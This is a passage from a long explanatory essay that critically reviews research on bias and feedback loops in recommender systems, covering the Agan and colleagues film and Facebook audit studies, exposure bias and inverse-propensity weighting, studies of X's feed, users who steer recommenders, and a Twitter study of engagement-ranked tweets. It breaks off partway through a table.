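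The white men's choices were no more biased under pressure, so their results do not support the first step of the theory. They are not strong evidence against it, though, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a 2.7-point fall in the own-group advantage to a 2.1-point rise. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an increase of about 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.8. That average is crude, since the samples and the out-groups differ, and it is not clearly distinguishable from zero.

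Agan and colleagues interpret the second experiment as support for a different part of their theory, that a model can reveal bias too faint to detect in the choices it learned from. A summary of the work by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, describes this as "even more detectable bias than in the subject responses themselves." However, averaging can make a chance difference look as reliable as a real one, so a more detectable difference is not necessarily evidence of bias.

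In the simulation with click rates of 51% and 50%, the average p-value for the gap between the groups with 100 posts was 0.370 using the raw clicks and 0.080 using the model's predictions. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were really none, so the predictions seem to give much better evidence. But the simple linear model in the simulation exactly reproduces the average gap in its sample, including any part due to chance, and removes most of the scatter needed to judge how large that part might be. By a rough calculation with the same spreads, a test on the predictions would find a "significant" gap about 70% of the time even if the two groups had identical click rates, compared with 5% for a sound test.

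The film models may have the same problem. The researchers trained one model per condition in each experiment, and the standard errors for the rankings appear to treat those models as fixed. If so, they measure how consistently a given model favours the own group, but not whether a model trained on another few hundred white men would do the same. Retraining the models many times on resampled participants would test this. Without that test, the 1.4-slot difference between the white men's models is weak evidence that rushed choices contained more bias.

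The difference between the models could also be real without rushed people being more biased. If they paid less attention to a film's genre and quality, those features would predict their choices less well, and a name effect of the same size would account for a larger share of what the model could predict. The model would then give names more influence over the ranking. The paper notes that a modest group effect matters more when little else is predictable, but it does not test whether this explains the difference between the conditions.

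The film models had little information for ordering one person's films besides the recommender's race and gender. Six of their ten inputs describe the participant, such as age and education, and are the same for every film on that person's list. Of the four that can differ between films, two are the race and gender of the person who recommended the film, and the others are its IMDb rating and whether it is in the participant's favourite genre. A commercial system has far more information about each item and would probably give the recommender less influence, so the number of slots in these experiments is a poor guide to the size of the effect on a real platform.

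Percentage points and slots also cannot be compared directly, so it is hard to tell how much the models enlarged the bias. One measure that works for both is how often an own-group film beats an out-group film when one of each is drawn at random. For the rushed choices in the general sample, this is about 51.5%, counting ties as half a win. For the model trained on those choices, a lead of 2.7 slots is equivalent to about 56% if the list held all 42 films, or about 60% if it held only the 26 that participants typically saw. By this measure the model enlarged the gap, largely because its scores are much less noisy than single yes-or-no choices.

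### Putting the model's ranking in front of people

In a third experiment, Agan and colleagues tested whether a biased ranking changes what people choose. They recruited 757 white men and rushed all of them. Half saw the films in random order, and half in an order set by the model trained on the earlier white men's rushed choices. This time the model ranked own-group films 8.3 slots higher, compared with 3.3 in the earlier test. The 8.3-slot increase was about the same as the increase for films in the participant's favourite genre.

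Own-group films made up 82% of choices when the films were in random order and 89% when the model ordered them. Part of the increase came from people seeing more own-group films, since few scrolled through the whole list. But even among the films they saw, the own-group advantage grew by 3.5 points (standard error 1.2). The researchers call this a double penalty because a ranking makes people less likely to see out-group content, and people's own bias makes them less likely to choose it when they do.

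The experiment gives better evidence that the ranking contributed to the bias than that the people did. With the films in random order, the own-group advantage was 0.8 points and not significant, so two separate samples of rushed white men had shown no clear preference for their own group. Ranking the films still produced one. It would have done so whether the model had picked up a faint prejudice or a fluke in its training data, and a system trained on the new choices would be learning from data with a clear bias.

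The instructions may have contributed. They told participants who saw the model's order that it reflected "what we think you'd like most", but the other group got no such message. Some people may have chosen from the top of the list because they trusted the ranking.

### The follow-up experiments

In May 2025, Agan and colleagues registered new film experiments to test whether haste increases the own-group advantage. Some of their proposed corrections depend on the answer, because they assume that more automatic behaviour contains more bias. They plan two experiments, each with 1,600 white men, half of them rushed. One keeps the five-minute limit and the other cuts it to one minute, because the researchers do not know how fast people must go before they feel stressed or act automatically. Even the unrushed participants in the general sample took less than six minutes, so the one-minute limit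 should be a much stronger test.

Each experiment is designed to detect a difference of 2.1 points between the rushed and unrushed groups, which is the estimate from the general sample. If the real effect of a five-minute limit is closer to the combined estimate of 1.1 points, an experiment of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it, on the usual assumptions.

According to the change log on the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record the designs of their trials, the researchers also changed their plan on 18 July 2025, the last day of the planned experiment period. They added the one-minute version, made the model's ranking a main outcome, and changed the main comparison from in-group status in general to the recommender's "race and/or gender". That wording leaves several ways to define the groups. A positive result would be more convincing if they had fixed these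 choices before the experiment began.

The registry entry was last updated that same day and contains no results. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the original paper by Agan and colleagues in 2023. It lists the paper as a working paper and gives no journal version.

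## The Facebook audits: friends' posts compared with friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues could choose which participants to rush in the laboratory, but they couldn't control how quickly people used Facebook. They instead compared two features that people seem to use at different speeds. News Feed, now called Feed, ranks posts. People react to many posts in one sitting, and little depends on any single reaction. People You May Know suggests new friends, and adding a friend is a rarer choice with longer consequences. If quick behaviour shows more own-group bias, News Feed should favour the user's own group more than the friend suggestions do.

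The researchers tested this with audits, which examine a working algorithm from outside by recording what it shows people. The own-group was people of the user's race in the United States and people of the user's religion, mainly Hindus and Muslims, in India.

### Do people choose friends more carefully?

Before relying on this difference in speed, Agan and colleagues surveyed 300 people in the United States. Each person answered the same questions about reacting to a post and about adding a suggested friend. The questions covered how much thought they gave the decision, whether they went with their gut, and how many seconds they took. On all nine measures, people reported more deliberation when adding friends, by 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations. The difference was 0.22 in a simple average of the measures, which researchers usually call small, and 0.4 with a method that gives more weight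 to answers that vary together.

The premise therefore holds, but only modestly. People may also be poor judges of their own automatic behaviour, since they pay little attention to it. The survey asked only about likes and the other emoji reactions, but Facebook's ranking uses much more. *Ranking and content*, an explanation by Facebook's parent company, Meta, lists over 100 prediction models for Feed, including some that predict how long a user will look at a post and whether they will comment.

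### Sixty posts and sixty suggestions

The US audit ran from March to October 2020 and covered 662 Facebook users. Each user received $20 for a video call of about an hour, during which they shared their screen and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their News Feed, not counting advertisements. They rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while a research assistant recorded the post's position and the apparent race of the person who had posted it. The analysis excluded posts by companies and covered the remaining 28,747, or about 43 per user.

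A group of 436 users then went through their first 60 friend suggestions in the same way, but rated how familiar they were with each person. Another 104 users instead showed the enumerator the posts they had most recently liked, reacted to or commented on.

The researchers did not tell participants or enumerators that the study was about own-group bias. When they asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. The enumerators judged race by eye, and their judgements of the participants matched the participants' own descriptions 85% of the time. Misjudging a poster's race puts the post in the wrong group, which would usually make any gap between the groups look smaller.

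In India, the researchers recruited 200 people through colleges and followed the same procedure, with enumerators judging religion from names. The published tables cover 183 of them for News Feed and 172 for friend suggestions.

To compare posts that users wanted equally, the researchers fitted the equation

slots above average = *a* + *b* × own-group + *c* × rating

Own-group is 1 for a post by someone from the user's own group and 0 otherwise. The rating is adjusted for how generously each user scored posts in general, so *b* is the own-group advantage when stated preference is equal. For friend suggestions, familiarity replaces the rating.

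The table gives *b* for each audit, with standard errors in brackets. The reweighted rows give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, so that the sample resembles the national population. The last column shows the difference between the two estimates, assuming they are independent, which is only roughly right because many people contributed to both.

| Own-group advantage, in slots | News Feed | Friend suggestions | Difference |
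|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) | 1.43 (0.30) |
| United States, reweighted | 1.19 (0.42) | 0.35 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.61) |
| India | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) | 0.96 (0.53) |
| India, reweighted | 1.16 (0.45) | 0.08 (0.39) | 1.07 (0.59) |

In both countries, News Feed ranked own-group posts more than one slot higher than out-group posts that users wanted just as much. Friend suggestions showed no detectable own-group advantage in either country.

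The theory, however, concerns the difference between the two features, and only the unweighted US sample shows it clearly. The Indian estimate for friend suggestions is so imprecise that it is consistent with an own-group advantage of 0.84 slots, not far below the 1.11 for News Feed. The US sample was 68% female and about 40% Asian, with an average age of 27. Reweighting it leaves the News Feed result similar, but doubles the uncertainty and moves the estimate for friend suggestions above zero, so the difference between the features is no longer statistically significant. Agan and colleagues nevertheless describe the reweighted US results as similar to the main ones.

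The standard errors may also be too small. They almost exactly match a rough calculation that treats all posts as independent, but each user contributed dozens of posts and some friends probably posted more than once. The US result for News Feed would remain significant even if its standard error doubled, while the Indian one would lose significance if its standard error grew by about 40%.

### How much is 1.19 slots?

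In a list of 60, a lead of 1.19 slots means that a random own-group post appears above a random out-group post about 52% of the time. The first ten items included 19.2% of own-group posts and 16.9% of out-group posts, so a user who stops after ten items is about 14% more likely to see an own-group post. In *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms*, which contains an earlier version of the study, Davenport (2022) puts the advantage at up to 25% for the first five items. In India, the difference in the first ten was 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of 0.9, so the true difference could easily be zero.

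Agan and colleagues call the US gap sizable. Own-group posts in the quarter that users least wanted to see appeared about as high in the feed as out-group posts in the next quarter up. But this comparison looks striking partly because the ratings were only weakly related to the ranking. A post rated one standard deviation higher appeared only 1.69 slots higher. Davenport reports a rank correlation between feed position and rating of 0.11 for own-group posts and 0.07 for out-group posts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

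Those correlations may matter more than the own-group gap, because they suggest that Facebook's ordering of posts had little to do with what users said they wanted, whoever posted them. Some of the weakness is expected because Facebook had already chosen these 60 posts as the most likely to interest the user, and similar posts are harder to rank. Users may also not have thought much about their ratings. Those who also rated friend suggestions got through 120 items in about an hour, at less than half a minute each.

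Users' ratings showed almost no own-group bias. In the US, 25.1% of own-group posts and 24.9% of out-group posts fell in the top quarter of ratings. Agan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm trained on quick decisions can become biased even when its users have no explicit bias.

### The double penalty

*Human Connections and Algorithmic Biases*, a 2022 set of slides by Agan, Davenport and colleagues, presents the argument that out-group posts on Facebook face the same double penalty as the out-group films, first from the ranking and then from users. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a user sees 50% of own-group posts and 40% of out-group posts, and reacts to 10% of the own-group posts they see but 8% of the out-group ones. They will react to 5% of all own-group posts and 3.2% of all out-group posts. Each penalty is 20%, and together they make the reaction rate for out-group posts 36%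 lower.

In Agan and colleagues' Facebook data, own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts that users most preferred, 50.5% of the first ten in News Feed and 59.9% of the ten that users had most recently interacted with. The researchers attribute the rise from 44.7% to 50.5% to the algorithm, and the further rise to 59.9% to users' own behaviour.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary table, in which 60.1% of all posts by people came from the user's own group. The most likely explanation is that the shares also count posts by companies, which belong to neither group. If every user had 60 posts, own-group posts would make up about 43% of the whole list and 50% of the first ten, close to the published numbers. Out-group posts would make up about 29% of both, while company posts would fall from about 28% of the whole list to 20% of the first ten. Among posts by people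 alone, the own-group share would rise only from 60% to 63%, so most of the apparent algorithmic penalty would come from Facebook ranking people above companies.

The 59.9% figure has a similar problem. If it counts companies' posts, it may be high because people like their friends' posts more often than companies' posts. If it excludes companies' posts, it is no higher than the own-group share of people's posts in the feed. It also comes from 102 users, while the other two shares come from 654.

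Davenport makes a better comparison by measuring how far each share exceeds its base rate. The excess was 50% to 100% larger among posts that users interacted with than among posts near the top of the feed, though the margins of error were wide. Those interactions took place in earlier feeds that the researchers did not record, so users may have been shown more own-group posts then. The film experiment with a biased ranking is still the better evidence for a double penalty.

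### Other reasons the two features might differ

The two features differ in more than how hastily people use them. Davenport concedes that the comparison is "obviously not a perfectly controlled experiment" and gives this as the reason for the laboratory experiments.

Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, which describes the feature as of December 2024, lists several such differences. The system predicts both whether a user will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept it, so it learns partly from the behaviour of people other than the user. It also has less interaction data than Feed, which can use a long record of how often a user interacts with each friend, because users have usually had little contact on Facebook with the people it suggests. Without that record, a model has less opportunity to learn that a user neglects out-group people, however carefully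 the user adds friends.

Bias could also affect who is suggested without affecting the order of suggestions. Meta draws candidates partly from friends of friends, so the list may reflect users' earlier choices of friends. In the US audit, 58.5% of suggestions were from the user's own group, almost the same as the own-group share of posts. Out-group suggestions had an average of 24.4 friends in common with the user, compared with 21.9 for in-group suggestions. If Facebook favoured people with many mutual friends, that would have lifted out-group suggestions and could have hidden a bias against them.

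Familiarity is a poor substitute for preference here, because a user may know a former boss very well and not want to add them as a friend. The substitution hardly affects the estimate, since own-group and out-group suggestions had nearly the same average position even before the adjustment. But without knowing whom users wanted to befriend, we cannot tell whether equal positions were unbiased.

### Closeness, groups and posts that nobody saw

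Some of the News Feed gap might arise because Facebook favours posts from close friends, if those friends tend to share the user's race. Agan and colleagues tested the most obvious version of this explanation, that Facebook favours family members. In one wave of the audit, 120 users said how they knew each poster. Among posts from non-relatives, own-group posts still ranked 1.16 slots higher (standard error 0.45).

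That answer works for family but not for close friends. The researchers could have tested closeness directly, because the same users rated how well they knew each poster from 1 to 7, but the paper reports no such test. The equal ratings are some evidence against closeness as the explanation, since people would presumably want to see more from closer friends. Closeness is also hard to separate from the bias itself, because a user who absent-mindedly likes more posts by own-group friends leaves the same record as one who is closer to those friends.

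Some of the posters may not have been the users' friends, because 36.5% of the posts by people in the US appeared in Facebook groups, where members can be strangers. If Facebook ranked friends' posts above group posts, and friends were more likely than other group members to share a user's race, the audit would show a gap even if race played no part in how users behaved.

The audit also covers only the first 60 posts, which Facebook had already placed near the top. Feed now picks about 500 posts before ranking them, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026. Out-group posts further down are missing from the data, so the full gap could be larger. If out-group posts had to meet a higher standard to reach the first 60, the ones that did would be better than average for their group. Users might then rate them as highly as own-group posts, even if they prefer their own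 group's posts among all those available.

Finally, users may have rated out-group posts higher to avoid seeming prejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and that hiding a bias would require keeping a tally across 60 posts. They also argue that the same worry would apply to the friend suggestions, where they found no bias. The first reply is the strongest. Users could have been a little generous each time they saw an out-group friend without keeping a tally, and saying how familiar someone is is much less likely to seem prejudiced than saying you would rather skip their post.

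### Facebook's feed since 2020

Friends' posts were a much larger part of Facebook when the researchers collected their data than they are now. In *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), Facebook said that 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, friends' posts made up 30.6% of Feed views in the US in the third quarter of 2024. Meta put the figure at 19.2% for the first quarter of 2026, when 39.0% of views went to posts from accounts the viewer had no connection to. Meta has changed its categories since 2021, so the 57% figure is not strictly comparable with the later ones. SpaceDaily reported in November 2025 that a US court had found that Americans spend 17% of their Facebook time on friends' content.

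A bias in how Facebook ranks friends' posts would therefore affect much less of what people see than it did in 2020. The same process could still affect strangers' videos, which people often accept or reject within seconds, but the audits provide no evidence about those.

No later audit appears to have repeated the comparison by race or religion. The closest is the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, but its results for political groups went the other way, as stated preferences favoured the user's own side. They cite the Facebook audits as showing that ranking by stated preference reduces exposure to one's own group. They are probably right about the direction, but the effect would be small. Users rated both groups' posts about equally, so ranking people's posts by those ratings would have lowered the own-group share of the first ten posts from about 63% to about 60%.

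## How a ranking shapes the data it learns from next

The Facebook audits recorded each feed once, but a ranking also affects the feeds that come after it. Users can react only to posts the system shows them, so each ranking limits the reactions the system can learn from next. Through this feedback loop, a small habit can lead to a large difference in what a person sees.

### Ten rounds with two topics

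Suppose a user values posts about football and cooking equally but, out of habit, clicks on 12% of the football posts and 10% of the cooking posts. The system shows 100 posts a round. In the first round, it splits them evenly between the two topics and records about six clicks on football and five on cooking.

If each topic's share of the feed matches its share of the latest clicks, football gets 6/11 of the second round, or 54.5%. Football then has more chances to get clicks as well as a higher click rate, so the ratio of football posts to cooking posts grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and football fills 86% of the feed. A system that adds up all the clicks since the start also keeps drifting towards football, but more slowly, reaching 63% after ten rounds.

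A system could instead divide each topic's clicks by the number of times it showed that topic. It would then find rates of 12% and 10% in every round, however many posts of each kind it showed. If it split the feed in proportion to those rates, football's share would stay at 54.5%.

| Football's share of the feed | Follows latest clicks | Follows all clicks so far | Follows clicks per view |
|---|---|---|---|
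| After 1 round | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| After 5 rounds | 71% | 60% | 55% |
| After 10 rounds | 86% | 63% | 55% |
| After 20 rounds | 97% | 66% | 55% |

On reflection, this user would want football to fill 50% of the feed. The five points between 50% and 55% are the behaviour-preference gap. Dividing clicks by views does not remove this gap, because the user clicks on football at a higher rate. The rise from 55% to 86% comes from exposure bias, the distortion that arises because users can react only to what they see. Exposure bias compounds, and it can occur without a habit. If football got 60% of the feed by accident and the user clicked on both topics at the same rate, a system that followed click counts would have no tendency to correct the imbalance.

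X's ranking model predicts the chance of a reaction each time a post appears, so it is closer to the last column. But the steady 55% is optimistic, because someone who has seen more football will usually have more football in the history that X uses to find and rank posts. Sorting posts by score can also turn a small difference in predicted rates into a large difference in the order.

### Weighting by the chance of being seen

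Dividing by views is a simple form of inverse-propensity weighting, which statisticians use when some observations were more likely than others to enter the data. They call an observation's chance of entering the data its propensity. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares recommending a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers see the treatment's outcome only for people who received it.

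They wanted to measure how accurately a system predicts film ratings when most users have rated few films. Their estimate is

average error ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ (error / *P*)

where *N* is the number of possible pairs of a user and a film, *P* is a pair's propensity, and the sum covers only pairs with a recorded rating. A rating that had a 10% chance of entering the data counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar ratings that are probably missing.

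To test this, Schnabel and colleagues used a partly synthetic set of film ratings in which they knew every rating. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ones under-represented, as in real data. One set of predictions gave five stars to some films that users had rated one star. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on films that users had rated four stars. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

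The same correction removes the exposure bias from the football feed. After ten rounds of following click counts, the system shows about 86 football posts and 14 cooking posts, and records about 10.3 and 1.4 clicks. Dividing the clicks by 0.86 and 0.14 gives 12 and 10, the user's click rates per hundred posts. Football still leads by a factor of 1.2 because weighting makes up for missing reactions but doesn't correct for why the recorded ones happened. Removing that lead would require evidence that it comes from habit, which the propensities don't provide.

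It also makes estimates noisier. With only 14 cooking posts, the user has a 23% chance of clicking on none of them, which would make the estimated interest in cooking zero. Each click counts as about seven. Schnabel and colleagues show that the possible error grows as propensities become more uneven, and they describe a rescaled version that is often less noisy but slightly biased.

Weighting also requires every item to have some chance of being shown, known as its propensity. If a feed always shows the posts with the highest scores, all other posts have a propensity of zero and receive no reactions to weight. A platform that adds some randomness to its feed knows the propensities, but otherwise it has to estimate them. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) described checking the estimates used to correct exposure bias as an open problem.

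### Loops with fixed preferences

Most research on what happens over many rounds uses simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. In each round, every user chose one item, based on how much it appealed to them and how high it was in the list. An item in tenth place had to appeal to a user more than six times as much as the top item to be chosen over it.

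A simulation study compared four common types of recommender with a random list and with an ideal recommender that knew what each user valued. Some simulations trained the recommenders once, and others retrained them every round on the choices so far. The feedback loop made users' choices more alike without making them better off, and more rounds of training strengthened the effect. Users whose choices became more like others' also tended to get less value from them.

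This result depends partly on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the one whose preferences were closest by the algorithm's own estimates, which change every time it retrains. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) also tried pairing users by their true preferences, which stay the same. With those pairs, not every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did.

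The MusicLab experiment tested a simpler loop on real people. As Lerman describes it, participants evaluated songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by the number of earlier downloads. A few songs received most of the downloads, and a song's popularity varied widely between groups that used identical versions of the site. The researchers measured each song's quality in a control condition and found that it predicted popularity poorly.

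As in the table's click-count columns, early luck gave some MusicLab songs a high position, which brought them more downloads. MusicLab had no personalisation and no model that learned individual tastes, so it is evidence that exposure bias can compound but little evidence about habit. A high position may have persuaded people that a song was good, as well as making it easier to find.

Having language models play the users may not make simulations more realistic. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built language-model "twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with the people on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.20. The twins were also too rational, which would be a serious flaw in a study of habit and impulse.

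### Replies and outrage on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a loop on a live platform in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, the study behind Stanford HAI's report about X. They surveyed 715 American users about their values and used a browser extension to record their "For You" and "Following" feeds. An AI model then scored the posts for 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others.

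*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that posts from accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the "For You" feed tended to amplify posts that clashed with them. Over the next 24 hours, the posts people liked or reposted on X generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well and, among Democrats, clashed slightly on average.

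Epstein and colleagues propose that people argue with posts they dislike and X then sends them more posts like them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but in X's August weights, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If all other interactions were likes, replies would contribute about 42% of the total score.

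A feedback loop is plausible, but the researchers did not measure one over several rounds. In an article republished by Fast Company Middle East, they write that feeds tend to reflect the values of posts a user has replied to. A loop would produce that pattern, but so would exposure bias on its own, because people can reply only to posts they see. Researchers could tell the two apart by following the same users for weeks, or by randomly changing how much weight the ranking gives to replies and checking whether the feeds change.

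A feed could also clash with a user's values without a feedback loop from that user's own behaviour. Petrova reports that posts popular across the whole platform tended to fit Republican values better, which could make feeds clash more for Democrats regardless of what they reply to. If the comparison included posts from accounts that users did not follow, some mismatch would be likely even if X had picked those posts at random, because people tend to follow accounts that share their values.

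Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) goes further and says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that replies are so rare and that likes and reposts match people's values.

*斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送"煽动愤怒情绪"的内容* (2026) ("Stanford study: X's algorithm prioritises content that stirs up anger"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a response from X's former head of product, Nikita Bier. He said that X had adjusted its algorithm after the study came out and now recommended about a tenth as much of this content. Repeating the study could test his claim and would also show whether people's replies changed along with their feeds.

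### When the preference itself changes

A recommender may change a user's preferences as well as misjudge them. Someone who values football and cooking equally might come to prefer football after months of seeing little else. The prediction that they prefer football would then be correct, partly because the system acted on it. Asking users what they prefer can expose a wrong prediction, but a survey taken after the change would only confirm the new preference. To detect the change, researchers need earlier answers from the same person or a comparison with people randomly assigned a different feed.

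Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model preferences that change. In the typical case, a user's interest in an item rises by a small step if they click on it and falls by the same step if they see it and don't click. With a step of 0.01, the largest in their simulation, after about 280 appearances an item with a 73% chance of a click would reach 95%, and one that began at 27% would fall to 5%.

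One simulation modelled a single user, 100 items and a feed with five places. Both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items, except when the system chose at random. Systems with perfect information about the user narrowed faster than those that had to learn from clicks. Adding a little randomness to a perfectly informed system sped up the narrowing, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew even faster, but larger amounts slowed it. The best remedies were to continue exploring at random and to add new items at a steady rate, so that no item had to be recommended endlessly.

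The extreme outcome comes from the assumption that strong interests tend to get stronger and weak ones weaker. The simulation sets the threshold between strong and weak at a 50% chance of a click. On a feed where people react to only a few posts in a hundred, the same rule would make users lose interest in nearly everything. Jiang and colleagues also prove their result for other thresholds, but they note that real interests can't be observed directly and that their model treats items as independent.

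Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume nearly the opposite, that people's original opinions keep pulling them back. If we ignore the influence of friends, a user's opinion after a click is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and the position of the recommended post. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a user who starts at 0 and always clicks on posts at 1 settles at about 0.29. If the user stops clicking, their opinion returns to 0. Users in this model can therefore limit the change by clicking less when they notice they have drifted too far.

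An experiment on X casts some doubt on such an easy return. Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, reports that switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political views to the right, and switching it off did not move them back. This is much better evidence of changed opinions than any simulation. But it does not quite show that the change lasts without further exposure, because accounts people began following while the algorithm was on would still appear in their reverse-chronological feed.

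Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, cites experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Changing the feeds altered what people saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months.

### Users who steer the system

Many people know that their clicks affect what they see later. Someone may enjoy a silly song but skip it to avoid a week of similar ones. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this with 750 people and a music player they built. They told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. Everyone first listened as they normally would, then received one of three randomly chosen descriptions of how the system learns people's tastes.

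Participants who heard that a music recommender mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who heard that it mainly used listening time. The researchers controlled the songs, so differences in recommendations could not explain the gap. Some people may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, but the promise of personal recommendations also changed behaviour, which suggests that many were trying to improve their own results. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

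The experiment told people how an algorithm works, which platforms rarely do so plainly, so the 1.9 figure is not an estimate of steering on Spotify or X. But the experiment undermines the assumption behind most loop models and inverse-propensity weighting that a person would react to an item the same way under any algorithm. A listener may skip a song because they dislike it, or because they like it but don't want the algorithm to overdo it. Steering can also narrow the gap between behaviour and preference when people hold back clicks they would later regret.

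Holding back takes foresight, because the user gives up something now for a later benefit. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight the user needs. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, System 2 decides whether to engage, and System 1 determines for how long. A platform offers tempting items, which hold people longer, and rewarding items, which are worth more to this user. The platform tries to maximise time spent, and it shows tempting items by default because so many other users prefer them.

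Say a tempting item is worth 8 to the user and a rewarding one 10. A user who always accepts the tempting item gets 8 every round. A user who refuses it gets nothing in that round but 10 in each later one, because the system learns from the refusal and switches. If the user values each round γ times as much as the one before, refusing is better when 10γ is more than 8. Shirali converts γ into an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many rounds ahead the user takes into account. Refusing is worthwhile only if

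horizon > rewarding value / (rewarding value − tempting value)

In this example, the user has to look more than five rounds ahead to have a reason to decline the tempting item. If that item were worth 9.5, the user would have to look more than 20 rounds ahead. People with shorter horizons keep accepting the tempting items, and the system keeps showing them.

A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, lowers the threshold. If the tempting item holds people twice as long as the rewarding one and the effort of signalling is set at 0.5, the threshold falls from 5 rounds to 3.25. The signal helps less when the temptation is stronger. If the tempting item holds people ten times as long, the threshold falls only to 4.85, because the user still has to turn down most tempting items to make the system switch.

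These results are purely theoretical and rest on assumptions that favour users, namely that they know what each item is worth to them and that the system has complete information about their strategy. By the same arithmetic, the original threshold would rise from 5 rounds to about 23 if the system responded only after five refusals. People acting in haste or out of habit are probably the least likely to think that far ahead, so those with the widest gap between behaviour and preference may be the least able to correct it.

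Some people try to steer other people's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had engaged with or avoided content for this reason. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

In one model, a system with limited data can miss a minority's tastes and recommend popular items to everyone. If enough other users deliberately engage with a niche item, the minority gets better recommendations. The researchers then altered real reading records from Goodreads to simulate such a campaign, and recommendations for niche readers improved with little loss of overall accuracy. However, the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than a real campaign could expect to recruit.

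### Creators who follow the rewards

The people who write posts and make videos also respond to the ranking. Clementson argues, in a commentary that does not measure the effect, that they learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to see. Lerman cites research in which users shifted what they expressed towards content that gets high engagement. X's decision to label posts that fish for replies suggests that the company has noticed something similar.

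Creators can restart the compounding that a correction for exposure had stopped. When the football feed follows clicks per view, football stays at 55%, assuming there are equal numbers of football and cooking posts to choose from. But if creators notice football getting more views and, in each round, make posts in proportion to each topic's views in the previous round, the supply of football posts grows. The user's habit gives those posts a further advantage, and football again reaches 86% of the feed after ten rounds.

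Real creators would respond more slowly and less completely, so this example gives an upper limit. Inverse-propensity weighting would not prevent the change, because it corrects for which of the available posts people saw, not for changes in what creators post. Switching to a reverse-chronological feed would not immediately undo the change either if the accounts a user follows had already started posting more football.

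## What users say about the posts that engagement ranking picks

A feedback loop does the most damage when the ranking starts from a wrong estimate of what users want. Researchers can check for this by showing people posts an algorithm picked for them, mixed with posts it didn't pick, and asking which they want. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and published the final version of the study in 2025.

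### Twitter users rate two feeds

A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each user's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the user's reverse-chronological feed. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of whom people follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

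Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. They rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also judged which way it leaned and whether it was hostile to the other side. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent). The survey took about half an hour, and people could take it up to four times. There were 1,730 responses in total.

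The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). They left readers angrier (0.27 SD), slightly happier (0.12 SD) and with a worse opinion of their political opponents (0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judge the tweet authors' emotions and politics, and the results were similar.

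These effects would look smaller to someone scrolling, because they are measured in standard deviations of users' averages over about ten tweets, and averages vary less than single tweets do. In standard deviations of single tweets, the 0.47 effect is about 0.2. Some anger was present in 26% of the ranked tweets and 18% of the reverse-chronological ones.

The answers to the last question, from Milli and colleagues' supplement, were as follows.

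| Tweets | Wanted | Indifferent | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
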